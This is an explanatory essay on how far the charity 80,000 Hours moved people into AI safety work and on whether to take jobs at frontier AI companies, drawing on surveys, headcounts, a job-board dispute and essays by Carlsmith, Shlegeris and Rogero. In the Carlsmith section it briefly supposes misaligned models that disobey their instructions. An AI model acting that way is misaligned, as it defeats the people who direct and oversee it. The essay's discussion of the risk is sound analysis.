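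Outsiders can check little of this, because 80,000 Hours can't share much of its data, which includes personal details and other organisations' private analyses. One reader of an evaluation criticised the method, saying that 80,000 Hours seemed to ignore replaceability (whether someone else would have filled the job) when people took jobs in effective altruism organisations. If so, the charity was overvaluing some of its best results.

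### What people in the movement give the credit to

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, regularly surveys people in effective altruism. The charity 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents to the 2024 survey named it as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. When asked what had most influenced their ability to do good, 34% named the charity, second only to personal connections. Personal contacts and the 80,000 Hours website were already among the most common answers in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*.

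Respondents could give several answers, so the 59% who named the charity doesn't mean that it brought in 59% of the movement. The survey also misses anyone who entered AI safety through a university or an employer and was never involved in effective altruism. Joining the movement also doesn't mean accepting the ranking. In the 2022 survey, about 36% of the people who had come in through 80,000 Hours rated animal welfare four or five out of five as a priority, compared with 42% of all respondents. If the charity was turning people away from animal welfare and towards AI, the effect on their stated views was small.

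A survey by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) comes closer to the people in question. In late 2020 it surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work meant to protect the long-term future. It invited people whose careers it expected to do unusually large amounts of good, and the survey took them two hours or more. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that 80,000 Hours was among the top influences on every measure of impact the researchers used. So were the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

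On one measure, organisations of all kinds got roughly 40% of the credit and individuals 30%, and most of the rest went to written work and local groups. The researchers found a much flatter spread than one they had thought plausible, in which a few efforts would matter over 100 times more than the others.

Most of the influence that respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018, around when AI rose to the top of the list, so the timing suits the question. The sample is less suitable. Rose warns that the data consist mainly of success stories and reveal little about people who gave up or were put off. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, also took advice on the survey's design from the leaders of 80,000 Hours and other organisations the survey asked about. Given the survey results, it is hard to believe that 80,000 Hours had no effect on these people. But someone who read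 Bostrom at 19, joined a student group and then had an advice call may not know which of these they could have done without.

### Where MATS trainees went

MATS is a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. It began as a small pilot in the winter of 2021–22 and had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd.

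In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent reported working on capabilities, and two more did so in replies that arrived too late for the statistics. MATS generally counted safety roles at frontier AI companies as alignment work.

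The 72 were 46% of the alumni. If none of the others was still doing alignment research, the true share would be about 36% instead of 78%, and if all of them were, it would be about 90%. Even 36% is high for a career that barely existed ten years earlier, but people apply to MATS because they already want this career. MATS reports that it asked the 63 participants of winter 2023–24 how they might have spent that season without the programme, and let them give more than one answer. 24% said they might have done alignment research alone, without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something else. The programme therefore seems to have redirected some people and helped others do what they had already chosen.

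A later survey, with 123 replies in 2025, is harder to use. In one table, MATS links all 18 respondents from the latest cohort to frontier AI companies and 94% of them to AI safety organisations. The accompanying text gives lower figures of 50–80% or more for safety organisations. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

Applications have risen much faster than places. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a roughly twentyfold rise in applications over three years. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 people. About 26% of those applicants said they had applied to an earlier programme, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* If nobody was reapplying at the start of the three years and a quarter were by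 the end, the number of first-time applicants still rose about fifteenfold.

MATS and 80,000 Hours can also both claim credit for the same person. MATS recommends 80,000 Hours' career guide and job board to people who want to get in, and 80,000 Hours counts places at MATS among its job-board placements. Both claims may be fair if the person needed both kinds of help, but adding the two organisations' totals would count that person twice.

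### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed recent count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, dates from September of that year. Its author listed the organisations working on AI safety and estimated how many full-time staff each one had. He had put the field at about 400 people in 2022, 300 of them technical researchers. By 2025 the estimate was 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. Sorting his list by type of employer gives roughly these numbers:

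| Employer | Technical | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies building large models | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Governments | 50 | 85 | 135 |
| Universities | 130 | 55 | 185 |
| Nonprofits, startups and others | 350 | 330 | 680 |

Readers soon found that the list overcounted in some places and undercounted in others. Someone at a Cambridge research centre, which was listed as having 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. An academic pointed out that many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and that the list left out much of China. The author agreed that he had counted the staff of AI safety organisations rather than everyone working on AI safety. One of those organisations, Apart Research, appears on the list twice.

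That is one reason the total is lower than the few thousand people in Qureshi's estimate. The charity's "more than 1,000" includes anyone who has moved towards AI risk, whether or not they work for an organisation on the list or still work on the problem. Comparing that figure with the total would therefore wrongly suggest that almost the whole field came through 80,000 Hours.

The figures for companies are the least certain. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column of 18 March, tried to count the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies wouldn't give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety, about 3% of more than 11,000 employees. The full text, reprinted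 in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, explains that the firm counted broadly, including temporary fellows and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff".

Three of the companies said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own, and xAI didn't reply. Anthropic objected that the estimate of 119 people "materially understates" the number of its staff whose day job is reducing risks, because safety work is spread across its teams. Anthropic had only 40 people in the field count six months earlier. Kidd says the company's alignment science team has been tripling every year, but at that rate 40 people would have become only about 70 in six months. Much of the gap between 40 and 119 must come from different definitions of safety work.

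### What else was happening

AI reached the top of the charity's ranking in 2016, but the field grew slowly at first. The technical half of the 2025 list includes only six organisations founded between 2017 and 2020, compared with 23 founded in 2021 and 2022 and 25 in 2023 and 2024. The list may leave out small groups that closed early, which would make it undercount organisations founded in the first years.

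If the ranking mattered, you'd expect a delay, because a student who read the charity's first AI profile in 2016 and then did a doctorate might have finished in about 2021. You'd also expect a delay if the ranking mattered little and people were responding to better AI models, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and later built ChatGPT on.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, too late to explain the organisations founded in 2021 and 2022 or most of the rise in applications for advice from 80,000 Hours. Those applications grew sixfold between 2020 and 2022 and by about two-thirds in the next two years. Some of that growth came from the charity's own spending, which nearly doubled in 2022. From 2023 to mid-2025 it spent $4.8 million on online advertising and sponsored videos, then cut back after finding that the advertisements weren't attracting enough promising people for the money.

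ChatGPT may have done much more to increase applications to MATS. They rose twentyfold while the charity gave about the same number of calls each year, so the calls can't be the main reason. Attitudes in universities also changed. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students.

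Employers and funders also created many more openings in AI safety. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Coefficient Giving had "huge amounts" of grant money to spend and that about a dozen venture capital firms were focusing on AI safety. The nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling in size every year. More money for salaries would have enlarged the field even if nobody had changed their mind about which problem mattered most.

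The grants and the charity's advice are not separate causes, though, because Coefficient Giving also informs and funds that advice. The funder might still have built much of the field if the charity had never ranked problems, but many of the charity's readers would have had nowhere to work without the jobs the funder created. Even in late 2025, after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS concluded that extremely selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out.

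High pay is a good reason to leave a university for a company, but a poor reason to choose a safety role over a capabilities role at the same company, unless safety pays more. According to Transformer, an average doctoral stipend in computer science is only about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes rivals using enormous salaries and strict non-compete agreements to keep their researchers. Many of the early MATS trainees don't seem to have come for the money. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend.

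AI companies recruit on safety as well as pay, and Fortune (2024) reported that concern for safety was helping them attract talent. A researcher who already worries about AI might join such a company after talking to friends there, without ever seeing a problem ranking. A ranking could still have influenced the researcher indirectly, through those friends, but no survey of the researcher would show this.

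On this evidence, the charity probably helped move some people into AI safety, most clearly those who entered through effective altruism in the late 2010s. The case is weaker for the far larger number who have become interested since ChatGPT. For them, the advice was one influence among many, and many of the others had grown stronger since 2016.

### What a trial could settle

A randomised trial could separate the effect of advice from these other causes. It would offer advice to randomly chosen applicants and later compare their careers with those of the other applicants. Both groups would have seen ChatGPT and the same salaries, so any reliable difference would be due to the offer of advice. In its 2022 review, 80,000 Hours listed its main kinds of evidence as surveys, case studies, data on how people use its services, and impressions of the quality of its work, none of which involves such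 a comparison.

*Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two trials by another charity, Animal Advocacy Careers. One tested an hour-long advice call similar to those given by 80,000 Hours, and the other tested a nine-week online course. For the call, the charity invited 68 of the 134 applicants at random and sent the rest an apology. For the course, it invited 161 of 321 applicants, and 42 of those invited finished it. Six months later, it asked everyone about their attitudes, career plans and other signs of change.

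Both services seemed to help, although neither changed people's attitudes much, and the calls had no statistically significant effect on career plans. But many people never answered the second survey, and more of them were in the control groups. If people dropped out because they felt let down or had lost interest, the groups were no longer comparable. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

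Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7 to 13 months after they applied, which avoided most of the problem with missing replies. The results looked promising, but most people would not have had time to carry out a new plan. The trial's author had searched for earlier experiments on this kind of advice and found only loosely related research.

The trial of calls was also small, with about 67 people in each group. If 10% of applicants would have moved into a new field without a call, calls would have had to raise that share to nearly 30% for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 700 people in each group.

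80,000 Hours could run such a trial. It gives about 1,400 calls a year, so advising the treatment group would take six months of its advisers' time. It already turns away most applicants, and it could choose at random among those it rates as borderline. After two or three years, it would have to look up everyone's jobs, ideally with a researcher who didn't know who had been advised. The trial wouldn't reveal much about the strongest applicants, because the charity would be reluctant to turn them away, and advising them may do the most good.

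Comparing people who get a call with people who don't also wouldn't measure the effect of the ranking, because both groups can read the list. To measure that effect, the charity could randomly vary which problem its newsletter recommends first and compare what readers do. The newsletter had more than 560,000 subscribers at the end of 2024, and the charity has already run a similar test to choose the cover of Todd's book.

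## What have advisers said about jobs at frontier AI companies?

Some of the people who moved into AI safety took jobs at frontier AI companies. 80,000 Hours has suggested such jobs for years, although its warnings about them have grown longer and more specific. By late 2026, one of its podcast hosts was telling employees of these companies to object loudly and, in some cases, quit.

### The first review

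At first the charity discussed these employers in articles about particular kinds of work. It suggested jobs at frontier AI companies as a good step in its career reviews of technical AI safety and AI governance. It also covered such jobs in its reviews of information security, software engineering and data collection for alignment. The job board listed vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety.

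*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes a complaint about these listings that its author sent to the charity's staff in about spring 2023. The author argued that OpenAI's push for larger models had led Google and others to copy and compete with it, that Anthropic seemed to be going the same way, and that the job board gave applicants no warning. The author also thought some of the listed jobs looked more like lobbying or engineering support than safety work. Staff defended the listings by pointing to articles on the charity's website, but removed one listing.

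In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a career review specifically about working at frontier AI companies. The organization considered such a job an important option whose impact was complex to assess. For people early in their careers, it thought the biggest effect was probably the career capital they would gain, because they were unlikely to do much good or harm directly.

The charity guessed that faster progress in AI capabilities was harmful overall because it left less time to reduce the risks, but it thought that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do some good. Its best guess was that it should sometimes recommend roles that might harmfully advance capabilities, though it could easily change its mind.

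It wasn't sure how this fitted with its own advice against harmful jobs. A careful company might be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, and in many value systems, failing to prevent a catastrophe is about as bad as causing one. Bernard Williams objected when utilitarians applied this reasoning to George, a chemist offered work on weapons. If Williams was right, the good that a careful company might do doesn't settle whether a particular person may help it build something dangerous.

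At the time, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety" to the charity, but it didn't feel confident enough to say which of them people should work for. Some people it consulted had strong opinions on this but disagreed with each other.

### Eleven anonymous answers

80,000 Hours had also run an anonymous survey asking whether someone who wants to help prevent an AI-related catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance AI capabilities, or "steer clear of them". It approached the 22 people it thought would be best informed, knowing that they held a range of views, and 11 replied.

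The charity published the answers, but its review describes them only as covering a range of views and doesn't count how many people took each side. A count wouldn't have meant much, since the charity had deliberately approached people who disagreed and half of them didn't answer.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the current version of the review, quotes one respondent in favour of taking such jobs. The respondent reasoned that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would have increased the research effort by a six-thousandth. The respondent thought this person's later contribution to safety, through learning from other fields and gaining influence over norms and decisions, was likely to be worth much more. The respondent also believed that speeding up AI slightly at that stage did little harm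 to safety, and said the argument didn't apply to large companies or funders.

If capabilities research as a whole adds ten percentage points to the risk of an existential catastrophe, an average author's six-thousandth share of that is about 1 in 60,000. On the figures in the earlier worked example, this is more than ten times the reduction in risk from one extra safety worker in a field of 10,000. An extra author would add less than the average because of diminishing returns. Still, anyone who counts tiny probabilities as a reason to do safety work also has to count them as a reason not to do capabilities work.

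80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions. It tells readers to try hard to build career capital somewhere else first, but it doesn't say the argument is always wrong.

### The dispute over the job board

In May 2024 the charity decided to rewrite its review because events of the past year, mostly involving OpenAI, had made it more worried about these companies. OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days and outlasted most of the directors. Several senior safety staff had since resigned. The company had also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

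On 3 July, before the new version came out, forum member Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had been so manipulative and reckless that effective altruism organisations should stop giving it free recruits. For example, OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of very advanced AI, but hadn't provided anything close to that. Raemon was inclined to drop Anthropic's vacancies too, but thought the case was less clear.

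Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need to know the company's culture well and keep their own judgement under pressure. Raemon thought a job board couldn't select for these traits, and so objected less to a long article about whether to work there than to a list of vacancies with an "apply" button.

Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, agreed with much of this and said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise existential safety. But he didn't regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer. After the news about OpenAI, the board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, which made up a small percentage of the jobs the company advertised. He argued that even a reckless company would want to keep its models from leaking to competitors, and that its success would be good for the world.

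Raemon and Barnes disagreed most about how to recognise a safety job. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that one of the listed alignment roles was closer to capabilities work that paid lip service to alignment. Barnes judged roles mainly by their team, and didn't expect OpenAI's descriptions of its teams to be straightforward lies. He said he would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. Both tests are useful because outsiders can apply them, but someone who took the job could spend about a year in it before the first test revealed a problem.

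One commenter asked what difference a listing made, since anyone who needed a job board to hear about OpenAI, the most famous AI company in the world, was unlikely to contribute much to safety. On this view, the listing mainly gave OpenAI some of the charity's good reputation. A disclaimer could make that worse, because readers would assume that a job listed despite the warnings must be very good. The commenter was fairly applying the charity's own counterfactual test. A listing could still help people find OpenAI's few safety jobs among its many others, but only if the board's staff can tell which they are.

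Another commenter suggested separating the employers the charity was happy to endorse from the rest. Someone else thought the job board should list the most useful jobs and be blunt about which employers were bad. In 2023, the staff had told an earlier critic that they planned to make their top recommended organisations look different from the others.

80,000 Hours kept the OpenAI listings on its job board but reworded its disclaimers. One critic called the new wording an improvement but still "pretty insufficient", and another couldn't find the disclaimer when skimming the page. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a commenter on the post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* was harsher, saying it was irresponsible to send people to OpenAI without warning them how it treated its employees.

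### "It's complicated"

The charity published the rewritten review in August 2024 and has edited it lightly since. The review's verdict is "it's complicated". In 2023 the charity had said that some of these roles might be very harmful for some people. In the rewrite it said that some might be extremely harmful, but it still thought a job at a frontier AI company was the best option for some of its readers.

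The new version sorts jobs much more firmly:

| Type of job | Advice |
|---|---|
| Technical safety research and engineering | Recommended for people who suit it |
| Information security, such as protecting models from theft | Recommended, and probably useful even at an irresponsible company |
| Designing the company's rules for releasing models safely | Recommended for people who suit it |
| Some AI governance research and advocacy | Recommended, with a warning that the company is helping to shape rules for itself |
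| Making models more powerful | Avoid, unless you trust the company's leadership and structure |
| Business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations | Avoid, with the same exception |

The last two rows cover the vast majority of jobs at these companies. The exception is narrow, since 80,000 Hours wants applicants to "feel awesome" about the company as a force for good. The charity also guesses that some supporting roles are helpful, such as an operations job that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company.

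The charity includes marketing and HR jobs because it thinks they speed up AI. A company that sells more can raise more money and build stronger models sooner, so this may be the main effect of a non-research job. The first review had been more optimistic, at least about junior capabilities roles.

The charity's rule of thumb is to avoid work if one of its main effects is to speed up transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did), as long as nobody knows how to build it safely. It calls the rule "pretty reasonable" but not always decisive, partly because an unusually responsible company might reduce the danger by staying ahead of careless ones.

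It also thinks that some kinds of capabilities work speed up AI progress more than others. In 2024 it considered training larger models the most dangerous kind, and said that people were generally less worried about work done after that training, such as fine-tuning. This part is now out of date, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model a month later, and such models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning done after the initial training. An engineer who chose fine-tuning in 2024 as the safer option could now be doing some of the work that most advances AI capabilities.

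The charity rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway, for much the same reasons Todd gave in 2015. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talented people, so an extra applicant probably increases how much work gets done.

### Who should go, and when to leave

The first review said that people would probably be happier in these jobs if they were comfortable with difficult, rushed and morally ambiguous decisions. The rewrite puts more weight on resisting the company's influence. It favours people who understand the risks very well, question the effects of their own work, follow strict security practices, are financially and psychologically able to leave, and are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. That last trait is hard to judge in yourself, and one reader worried that anybody who thought of themselves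 as smart and moral would take the advice as permission to apply.

Pay at frontier AI companies makes leaving harder. The companies often reward people for staying, at least for the first few years, and usually pay them partly in equity. A government or an independent evaluator may later hesitate to hire someone who still owns that equity, so someone who hopes to regulate or test these companies might do better to start elsewhere.

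The charity recommends keeping friends outside the company, so that you don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success. It also suggests spending time with other people who work on AI risk, and checking whether your role has changed. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other jobs during the hiring process. A reader suggested giving away at least the difference between your salary and what a safety job elsewhere would pay, so that you could be more confident you weren't there for the money.

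The charity also asks people to give more weight to a company's spending and deals than to what its staff say, because companies tend to hire people who already believe in them. It thinks people worried about catastrophe should prefer companies that acknowledge the danger and have teams working on it, which counted against Meta in 2024. For comparisons, it refers readers to the website AI Lab Watch, where Anthropic then had the highest score, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

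The review links to an article by Holden Karnofsky for more on what AI companies can do to reduce risks. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, the charity's largest funder, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The charity discloses this connection, which is relevant when weighing its advice.

The alternatives have multiplied since the first review. They include government institutes, think tanks, university groups, and nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities. The charity concedes that frontier AI companies offer better access to models, computing power and colleagues. But it points out that governments can't match the companies' pay, so they find it harder to recruit. The reasoning about replaceability counts this in favour of the government job, because the post is more likely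 to stay empty if you turn it down.

### What the charity asks of company staff in 2026

The advice became more urgent in 2026. That July, 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* that the board would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI had progressed faster than the writer expected. The board would keep junior jobs in those areas and link to other boards. Experienced people who use the board now see fewer alternatives to AI work, so its choice of AI employers matters more.

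On 22 October, 80,000 Hours (2026) published eight suggestions from Wiblin for staff at AI companies whose projects might have been "overtaken by events". He asked them to reassess whether their project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, or to stop it from going disastrously wrong. If it wasn't, he said, they should move immediately. In 2024 the charity had mainly asked employees to check that their work wasn't doing harm. Wiblin's test is much harder to pass, because even a useful safety project fails it if the person could do something more useful.

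Twelve days later, Wiblin called for more people to hold the companies to account. He wanted employees to object "loudly and clearly", and sometimes to resign and speak in public. He also wanted journalists to investigate, experts to explain what the companies were doing wrong, and advocates to publicize it. He argued that events were moving too fast to wait for governments, and that this kind of pressure had achieved a lot with modest effort.

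Wiblin criticised all three of the companies that the charity had described as reasonably inclined towards safety in 2023. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, and Google had introduced clauses restricting what its staff could say. Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft law under which the federal government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a court in Washington that the risk was imminent. Any order would expire after 45 days. He understood why Anthropic didn't want to give the Trump administration more discretion, but he thought the states should keep their own power to stop a company. He asked Anthropic's employees to say so internally, and expected the policy team to give way if they kept up the pressure.

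This differs from the charity's standing review, which says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. The review advises employees to raise objections selectively and spend almost all their working time on doing their jobs well, because criticism from high performers carries more weight. By the end of November, Rodriguez was passing on Claire Zabel's view that influencing AI companies, as an employee or from outside, is one of the three things most people should be doing. Zabel thinks that how employees use their voice might matter more than anything else they do at the company.

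The two differ partly because the review is for people deciding whether to join, while Wiblin was mostly addressing people who had already joined. Following the advice to speak up can still be risky. A reader of the 2024 review described representing about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute at a software company. The reader won, but was then called into several intimidating meetings with HR over trivial comments and became more reluctant to speak up.

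Wiblin thinks the pressure works partly because many people at these companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear losing staff and struggling to hire more. That fear depends on employees being hard to replace. Rodriguez warns employees that they will have influence only until AI can do their jobs, which she thinks might be very soon.

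## Does one more safety-minded employee make a frontier AI company less dangerous?

Wiblin and Rodriguez want worried employees to use their influence while they still have it. People with a job offer face an earlier choice, because they might do more good by staying out. They have to weigh the safety work they would do against the help they would give to a company that, in their own view, might cause a catastrophe. Roughly,

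net effect = risk removed by your safety work − risk added by speeding up the company − risk added by lending it credibility − risk you would have removed in another job

The sum should include credibility because respected safety staff make a company look more responsible, which can help it recruit, win customers and fend off regulation. The job you would otherwise take matters when you choose between offers, but it doesn't affect whether your presence makes the company less dangerous. Most people who argue about these jobs would probably accept something like this sum, but they disagree about how large each effect is.

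The figures in this table are invented. One unit is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and each figure already accounts for what the company's second-choice candidate would have done in your place.

| | Safety role | Capabilities role |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by your work and influence | 12 | 1 |
| Risk added by speeding up the company | 3 | 8 |
| Risk added by lending it credibility | 1 | 1 |
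| Risk you would have removed elsewhere | 5 | 5 |
| Net reduction in risk | 3 | −13 |

The safety researcher should take the job, but the margin is small. If the company uses the research to make a product that sells better, and the speed-up grows from 3 units to 7, the total falls to −1, because the researcher would lower the risk by 4 units at the company and by 5 in the other job. Someone with no other offer in AI safety should still accept.

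Even if they would otherwise do nothing useful, the capabilities researcher does harm unless their influence removes more than 9 units of risk. That might happen if they were senior enough to persuade the leadership not to go ahead with a dangerous release. One of the eleven respondents to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* survey similarly guessed in favour of taking a capabilities role and lobbying for work on AI risk if the role is very senior, but against it if the role is junior.

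### Carlsmith's case for joining

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why someone very worried about AI would join a company that builds it. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he studied how AI might cause a catastrophe. He left to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave.

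He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. As far as he can tell, neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He says that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any of these companies to go ahead.

He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier AI company can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, set an example for the industry, and back regulation with unusual authority. He feels worse about the current AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he says a fair comparison must also include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of hopes that depend on the company crippling its own business.

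Carlsmith says that whether Anthropic does good overall is not "a decisive crux" for his decision to work there. As a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so an ordinary employee of a harmful company does harm. But a particular person's work can have the opposite effect. Carlsmith knows people at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

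The sum supports Carlsmith on this point because it counts only what one person changes, not the company's total effect. The total still matters indirectly, because the more dangerous a company is, the worse it is to speed it up. Carlsmith relies mostly on intuition to answer the separate question of whether it is permissible to work for a harmful company even when the results are good. In *Are LLMs worth it?*, his future colleague Nicholas Carlini applies a stricter test, saying he wouldn't work at Anthropic if he thought language models were definitely bad for society on balance. He also warns readers that he stands to gain financially from the models' success.

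Carlsmith also questions how much his own job can help, because most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions wouldn't fix that. He still thinks the work is worth trying, partly because some harm could come from models that faithfully follow flawed instructions, and partly because it suits him. Some people would rather restrain AI development from outside. He replies that the world also needs to learn how to make AI systems safe, and he thinks insiders can help with restraint too, by sharing evidence of danger.

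He expects the move to have several downsides. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, although he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still expects some friction, and says he will have a strong reason to leave if he can't write as much as he wants to. His views may also change for bad reasons under his colleagues' influence. And people may take his move as an endorsement of the company, which is partly why he published a long list of disagreements with it.

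Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see his shares in it lose their value. One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable taking shares at all, arguing that somebody who helps evaluate Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose huge sums by concluding that a model is unsafe. This is a good objection, because being able to afford the loss makes that conclusion easier to reach but doesn't remove the reason to avoid it. Carlsmith accepts that some risk of distorted judgment remains.

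Another reader thought the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith campaign for an international treaty instead. This suggestion concerns the last term of the sum, the good he could do elsewhere. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about this term, but he chooses not to explain his thinking on it. Readers can therefore follow his general case but can't check whether the move was right for him, and they would have to work out their own alternatives before applying his conclusion to themselves.

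### Ten people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, imagines a much worse employer in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025). The company is in a great hurry, its leaders only talk about taking the risks seriously, and just ten of its employees are really concerned that its AI could cause a catastrophe. These ten have little influence, and they keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to let them do their work than to fire them.

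Shlegeris thinks these ten could substantially reduce the danger if they were thoughtful about it, and that every major AI developer should have at least some staff like them. Worried people outside the company, who will greatly outnumber them, could help by doing research that the ten can use. When people think about leaving a company with very few safety staff, he usually advises them to stay, though his advice depends on their skills.

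He doesn't extend this argument to Anthropic. Many people there would already try to put reasonable precautions in place, so he thinks one more such person adds far less. Someone might still go there to do research that other companies can use.

If each doubling of a company's safety staff does the same amount of good, hiring has diminishing returns within that company, and the eleventh safety employee does about eleven times as much good as the 120th. In the count that Olson obtained, Anthropic had an estimated 119 safety staff, nearly a third of the 373 at four companies. Olson remarks that all 373 might fit on one transatlantic flight.

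Nolan reported in 2025 that Anthropic was winning top engineers from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If staff worried about safety move the same way, they leave companies with few people like them for one with many. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may already have too much of the AI safety community's talent. This could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the field highly vulnerable if Anthropic goes wrong. He thinks his own work is better suited to Anthropic than to other employers, but beyond that he is "mostly just biting the bullet".

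The concentration may also affect where money goes. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that people who share friends, sources of information and a financial interest in Anthropic's success will come to similar views about what to fund. The essay acknowledges that new money from governments and other foundations could weaken the effect.

Two researchers at AI companies doubted that the ten people Shlegeris describes would achieve much. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, of Anthropic, commented under *Ten people on the inside* that Shlegeris "far overestimates the influence and resources" of worried staff at a careless company. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed. He thought ten very well-chosen people might achieve something, but that ten safety researchers picked at random "probably don't accomplish much". His main objection was that almost every useful precaution makes somebody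 else's work harder, and the ten would not have the power to insist on it.

They also disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. Shlegeris had pictured 3% of the company's total. Ten people would be only 1% of a thousand researchers, and Shah guessed that they would get more like 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than anyone else's. He didn't think this mattered much, since he thought people could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

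One commenter who defended the post accepted that some of the ten would need hustle and political savvy that are unusual among AI safety people. Another commenter warned that the company might decide that people who worry about misalignment always cause trouble, and stop hiring them.

Nobody in this exchange had measurements, and the critics were partly generalising from their own employers. But their objections limit the argument from scarcity. Companies with few safety staff often have leaders who don't care much about safety, so an extra person may be able to do least where safety staff are scarcest. Someone persistent and good at office politics might achieve more at such a company than a better researcher would.

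### The case for staying out

Joe Rogero thinks no job at a frontier AI lab is worth taking. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligence. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025), he answers no to every promising software engineer who asks whether to work at such a lab.

His main reason is that these companies exist to make AI more powerful, and none has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people. He expects most of their safety research to help them build the next model or give them an excuse to do so. Training models on human feedback, for example, began as an alignment technique and made chatbots good enough to sell. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this technique has arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance.

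Rogero supports many kinds of alignment research, although he expects most to fail, and suggests that people do it at nonprofits or go into policy. He argues that anyone a frontier AI company would hire as a researcher could probably do valuable research somewhere else. He also doubts that a new employee could warn others in time, because companies share their most sensitive information with senior people, an employee can usually blow the whistle only once, and there may never be a single moment when the danger becomes obvious.

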